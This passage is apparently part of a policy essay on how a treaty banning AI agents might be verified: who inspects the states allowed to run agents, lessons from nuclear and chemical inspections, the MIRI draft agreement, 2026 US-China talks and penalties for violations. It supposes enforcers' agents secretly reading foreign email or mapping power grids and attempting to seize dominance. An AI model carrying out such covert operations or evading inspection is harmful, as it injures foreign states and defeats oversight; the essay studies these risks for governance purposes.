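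In September 2002 the three parties declared the work finished. They had worked out the measurement methods and drafted a model agreement for inspections, but neither country ever signed such an agreement or submitted any material under it. By 2002 both countries had new presidents, and neither government showed much interest. They had also not settled how much material to submit. Laboratories continued to develop the equipment and demonstrated a version at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, in 2009. The main obstacle was political, because no treaty in force required the two governments to continue, no other state could make them, and they could stop without consequences for themselves.

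## Who would inspect the enforcers, and what would follow a violation

Enforcers of a ban on AI agents could abandon inspections of themselves as easily as the United States and Russia abandoned the Trilateral Initiative, unless other states agreed beforehand who would inspect the enforcers and what would happen if inspectors reported a violation.

Enforcers could inspect one another. They could also admit staff from an international agency, people sent by excluded states, or auditors from their own country who work inside the companies that build the agents. A good inspector would be independent of the enforcer, understand what the agents were doing, and tell excluded states enough to reassure them, but none of these candidates does well on all three.

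### Enforcers inspecting one another

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to watch each other's factories. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles big enough to hold a banned missile, but they couldn't enter the factory.

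Two countries that verify a treaty usually inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, and found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Mutual inspection would also suit the United States and China, the most likely enforcers. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would badly want to find a violation, and both countries have engineers who build agents and can guess how somebody might hide misuse.

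Excluded states would get much less from it. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so European governments, whose cities the missile could reach, had no inspectors' reports and relied largely on American intelligence. NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following August.

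Enforcers might also keep quiet about each other's violations. Suppose Chinese inspectors discover that American agents have been reading the Brazilian trade ministry's email. China could tell Brazil, or it could keep quiet in exchange for American silence about a Chinese operation in Vietnam. Requiring inspectors to send every report to all parties would make such a bargain harder, but inspectors could still leave things out of their reports.

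### An international agency

In the same data, treaties with many parties relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, against 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The percentages show what governments chose, not whether it worked. But agencies also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other, which matters for AI agents because they work around the clock and leave most of their evidence in logs.

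An agency would struggle most with expertise. Inspectors at the IAEA and at the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, by the same account, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced staff. AI changes so quickly that an agency would have to keep rewriting its procedures, whereas chemical weapons inspection procedures have changed little since 1997. Higher pay could solve part of this. Fifty inspectors paid $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which governments could afford if they considered it important.

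Excluded states would learn the agency's conclusion but probably little of the evidence, as neighbours of a country under IAEA safeguards do now. They would have more influence if they held seats on the agency's board.

An inspection agency would need experts, and most people who understand the strongest agents work for companies in the United States or China. The agency would therefore probably borrow staff from the governments it was inspecting or from their rivals. The United Nations relied on borrowed staff in Iraq, and one government took advantage of the arrangement.

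### The inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. UNSCOM had no satellites or spy planes, so the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Iraq for it.

Help from foreign intelligence services was useful and probably necessary, since the commission would have been easier to fool without it. Iraqi officials were moving documents and equipment ahead of the inspectors. By 1996 some inspectors were using radio receivers to record the radio traffic of the units that organised the concealment, and they needed the intelligence services to make sense of the recordings.

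American intelligence then used the arrangement for its own purposes. US newspapers reported in early 1999 that, without telling the commission, it had placed its own people on the teams and hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military messages, which were valuable to the United States because it wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

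By then UNSCOM's work was over. Its inspectors left Baghdad in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let the commission back. The bombing's targets included the security services that the inspectors had been studying. Iraqi officials had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made that complaint look partly true.

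A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. His inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but the United States still invaded.

Blix's rules would suit an agency that inspected AI enforcers, although the danger would be different. In Iraq, the spies worked for a strong state against a weak one. An agency inspecting American AI agents would have to worry about staff who reported to Beijing or wanted to sell a copy of the agents. The agency would probably also check that excluded states were keeping the ban, and there it would face the same problem as in Iraq, because an enforcer's nationals could map a country's networks while claiming to look for forbidden agents.

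### Inspectors sent by excluded states

Excluded states could send their own inspectors instead of borrowing staff. A Brazilian or Kenyan inspector would have little reason to protect the United States or China, and her government would hear the findings from somebody it trusted. But many excluded states are allied with one of the enforcers, and China would not regard an Australian inspector as neutral. Drawing each team by lot from a large pool would help reduce this problem.

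An enforcer could still reject every proposed inspector who understood AI agents and accept the rest. A state under IAEA safeguards may reject inspectors the agency proposes, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to remove several of the most experienced inspectors working in the country. A treaty could limit refusals, for instance to one nominee in five.

Inspectors don't need expertise in AI agents for some of the work that most affects trust. A competent engineer from Nairobi could draw the random sample of agent sessions, guard the computers that rerun them and watch the verdict come out, without knowing how to build an agent or reading any secret records. But she would need help to judge whether a session that mapped a power grid was really a search for rogue agents.

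Excluded states could also collect evidence from their own network logs. They would want enforcers to promise not to interfere with that monitoring or hide from it. The treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied contain ten clauses against interfering with another state's surveillance and seven bans on concealment, all in two-party treaties. A treaty that gave a hundred governments the same protection would be new.

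### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors who work inside an AI company would know the agents best. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions two American precedents for stationing officials permanently in private businesses. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

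AI companies made milder promises in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

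These evaluators and auditors would at best be independent of the company, but not of the government, which could classify the work and exclude them. An enforcer is also likely to run its agents on its own servers, so an auditor at the company that trained the model would not see what the agents do.

European law has the same gap. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. If an EU member became an enforcer, it would very probably put the agents it used to hunt rogue agents in that category. The exemption would then prevent the EU's model-evaluation body from inspecting the agents that excluded states most want checked.

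Excluded states would learn only what the company or its government chose to publish. Domestic auditors could still help by telling international inspectors whether a declaration matched what they had seen, and a treaty could protect auditors who did so.

The best arrangement would probably have the rival enforcer supply engineers who know what to look for, an agency employ and pay the other inspectors, people from excluded states draw the samples, and every party receive the same verdict. Nobody has tried this combination for any weapon, and the most detailed draft treaty on AI gives excluded states a smaller role.

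### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people, published its draft in November 2025. The draft has no tier of enforcers with their own agents, but it privileges the United States and China as the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of a technical body, and approves challenge inspections, which are on-demand inspections of suspicious sites. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other states may join the council's discussions if invited.

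The same limits apply to every party, including these two. Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared. States must register these chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors continuously check the chips' use on site.

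Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower figure. Inspectors from either country could therefore stop a training run in the other. No nuclear-weapon state has given a rival that power over its civil nuclear plants.

The authors considered letting states submit their chips voluntarily, which would have been easier to negotiate, but decided that this probably could not give enough assurance. Some owners would refuse, and even willing governments would not trust each other. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. This is a good argument against copying the nuclear treaty's voluntary-offer agreements.

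The draft therefore gives the United States and China control of the procedure but does not exempt them from it. If Brazil wanted to train a mid-sized medical model, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree, unless the technical body had made an exception for such work. Brazil would have no say if the United States wanted to train one. The two leading states would also interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations around the world, and receive information about declared training runs from the technical body.

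Other parties could take part in monitoring declared chips and in checking that each state had gathered its chips together, including through on-site inspections. They could also use their own satellites and intelligence, and each would have a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict. But they would have trouble forcing a challenge inspection. The council approves these inspections and acts by consensus, so Article III appears to let the United States block one on its own territory.

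The Chemical Weapons Convention, the paper's model for challenge inspections, handles this better. Any member can demand an inspection, the inspected state cannot refuse, and the organisation's council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. But no member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator is backed by a great power, since somebody has to make the accusation. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. For an enforcer, the trigger could be a visit that appears in an excluded state's logs but not in the enforcer's own record.

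The draft also allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites. A military or intelligence data centre might have more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. The draft acknowledges that this could damage the agreement if other states thought it unfair. An enforcer's agents would almost certainly run at such a site, so inspection would be lightest where excluded states had most to fear.

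Finally, the draft governs the making of new AI systems much more than the use of existing ones. According to the draft, inspectors can check far more easily whether somebody is training a new system than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, and nobody knows how hard the second kind of check would be. The draft could largely leave that problem aside because the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. A treaty that allowed enforcers to use agents would have to address how to inspect that use from the start, because the agents would be working every day.

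The main argument for a council of two is speed, since a small council can change a threshold in days. Also, no agreement would work without both countries. Both points support giving the two countries a large say in the rules for everyone, but they are a poor reason to let either one veto an inspection of itself.

### Diplomacy from September to November 2026

No government had adopted anything like the MIRI draft by late November 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

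The next round took place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, which he summarised as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

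The two governments put none of this in writing after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. China's public account was vaguer. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua for Xi's remark that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". An unwritten understanding gives inspectors nothing to check. Even a written one would not have limited an enforcer much, because an officer could comply by personally approving every session of an agent that was reading a neighbour's email.

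The incident channel is closer to verification, since one government's notice is a kind of declaration that the other can compare with its own logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a notice would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an incident at all and who would staff each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

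Other governments wanted something broader. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had 22 signatories at launch and stayed open for more. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists its demands: mandatory testing and independent evaluation by companies, common standards and shared incident reports among governments, and a possible new institution under the United Nations. The declaration, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), describes an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

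This was the closest governments had come to proposing an agency that could inspect enforcers. But the declaration is not binding, and it does not mention inspecting governments' own agents. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch. Trump has since said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, accuses the two powers of building "a private room for themselves". It argues that the Cold War hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. A channel between two capitals may prevent a misunderstanding, but it excludes the other 191 members of the United Nations and gives them no verification. The author fears that the two governments will in time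 set rules for everyone else.

The complaint about exclusion is fair. The fear about rules had not come true by November, because Washington and Beijing had agreed on almost nothing, and three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Tribune's practical advice is still sound. It urges India to use the rivalry to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions.

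### When inspectors find a violation

If inspectors reported that American agents had mapped Argentina's power grid without authorisation, the usual course would be to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA's board does when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. The Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China are permanent members, and either can veto a resolution.

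In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, but the United States, a permanent member, vetoed the resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions, and members have seldom observed the rule.

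A weaker penalty also means inspectors must catch a larger share of violations to deter an enforcer. In the invented example used earlier, an enforcer that would lose the whole agreement if caught, a loss of 10, was deterred once inspectors could catch about 15 percent of failed attempts to seize dominance. With a loss of 5, they would have to catch about 29 percent, and with a loss of 2, about 73 percent. If the loss were below roughly 1.5, even certain detection would not deter the enforcer.

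A treaty should also distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse. If an enforcer's agent accidentally entered a hospital's network and the enforcer reported it the same day, the enforcer should have to repair the damage and explain the fault. Concealment, repeated lapses and orders that broke the rule should bring heavier penalties. If promptly reported accidents were punished as severely, enforcers would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

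The lightest response is publication. The agency would send its verdict to every party as soon as it was ready, without a vote, so that no enforcer could block it. Argentina could then look for the intruder and close the way in. But a powerful state can tolerate the embarrassment, as the United States did after the Nicaragua ruling. Publication would work better on an enforcer that needed other countries' permission to operate, because any of those countries could withdraw its consent to having the enforcer's agents in its networks.

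Treaty members could go further and suspend the enforcer's privilege by a vote in which nobody has a veto. The chemical weapons organisation did something similar after Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end an inquiry that had blamed Syria for a nerve-gas attack. The next year, members gave the organisation's own staff the power to name culprits, and in April 2021 they voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The suspension did not make Syria change its policy, but the members showed that they could still act after a great power had used its veto in the Security Council.

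Suspending an enforcer would be much harder than suspending Syria's vote, because the enforcer would still have the agents. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council might be able to switch off chips remotely when inspectors cannot verify compliance, but the United States sits on that council and could veto the order. Other states could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, though this would take time to have an effect. Suspension would also leave fewer parties hunting rogue agents, and if the United States lost its privilege, China might be the only lawful holder of restricted agents. America's allies would probably vote against suspending it whatever the evidence showed. A suspension limited to the offending programme, or to operations abroad, would be easier to pass.

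The most drastic response would be to release the excluded states from the ban. This has some basis in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can allow any party to suspend its own obligations when another's serious breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually have disarmament treaties in mind, but the rule would also fit a ban on AI agents well if an enforcer had turned its agents against its neighbours.

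The objection to releasing excluded states from the ban is that it would spread the agents the ban is meant to prevent. Few of these states have enough chips to build strong agents, so most would gain only more neighbours with dangerous systems. Knowing this, an enforcer might not believe the threat of release. Excluded states could make it more credible by writing in a smaller release, which would let them run a declared number of defensive agents on their own networks under the same inspections as the enforcers. But somebody could steal an agent from any new holder, so the number of holders would have to be small, and the states left out would have the same complaint against the new holders as against the enforcers.
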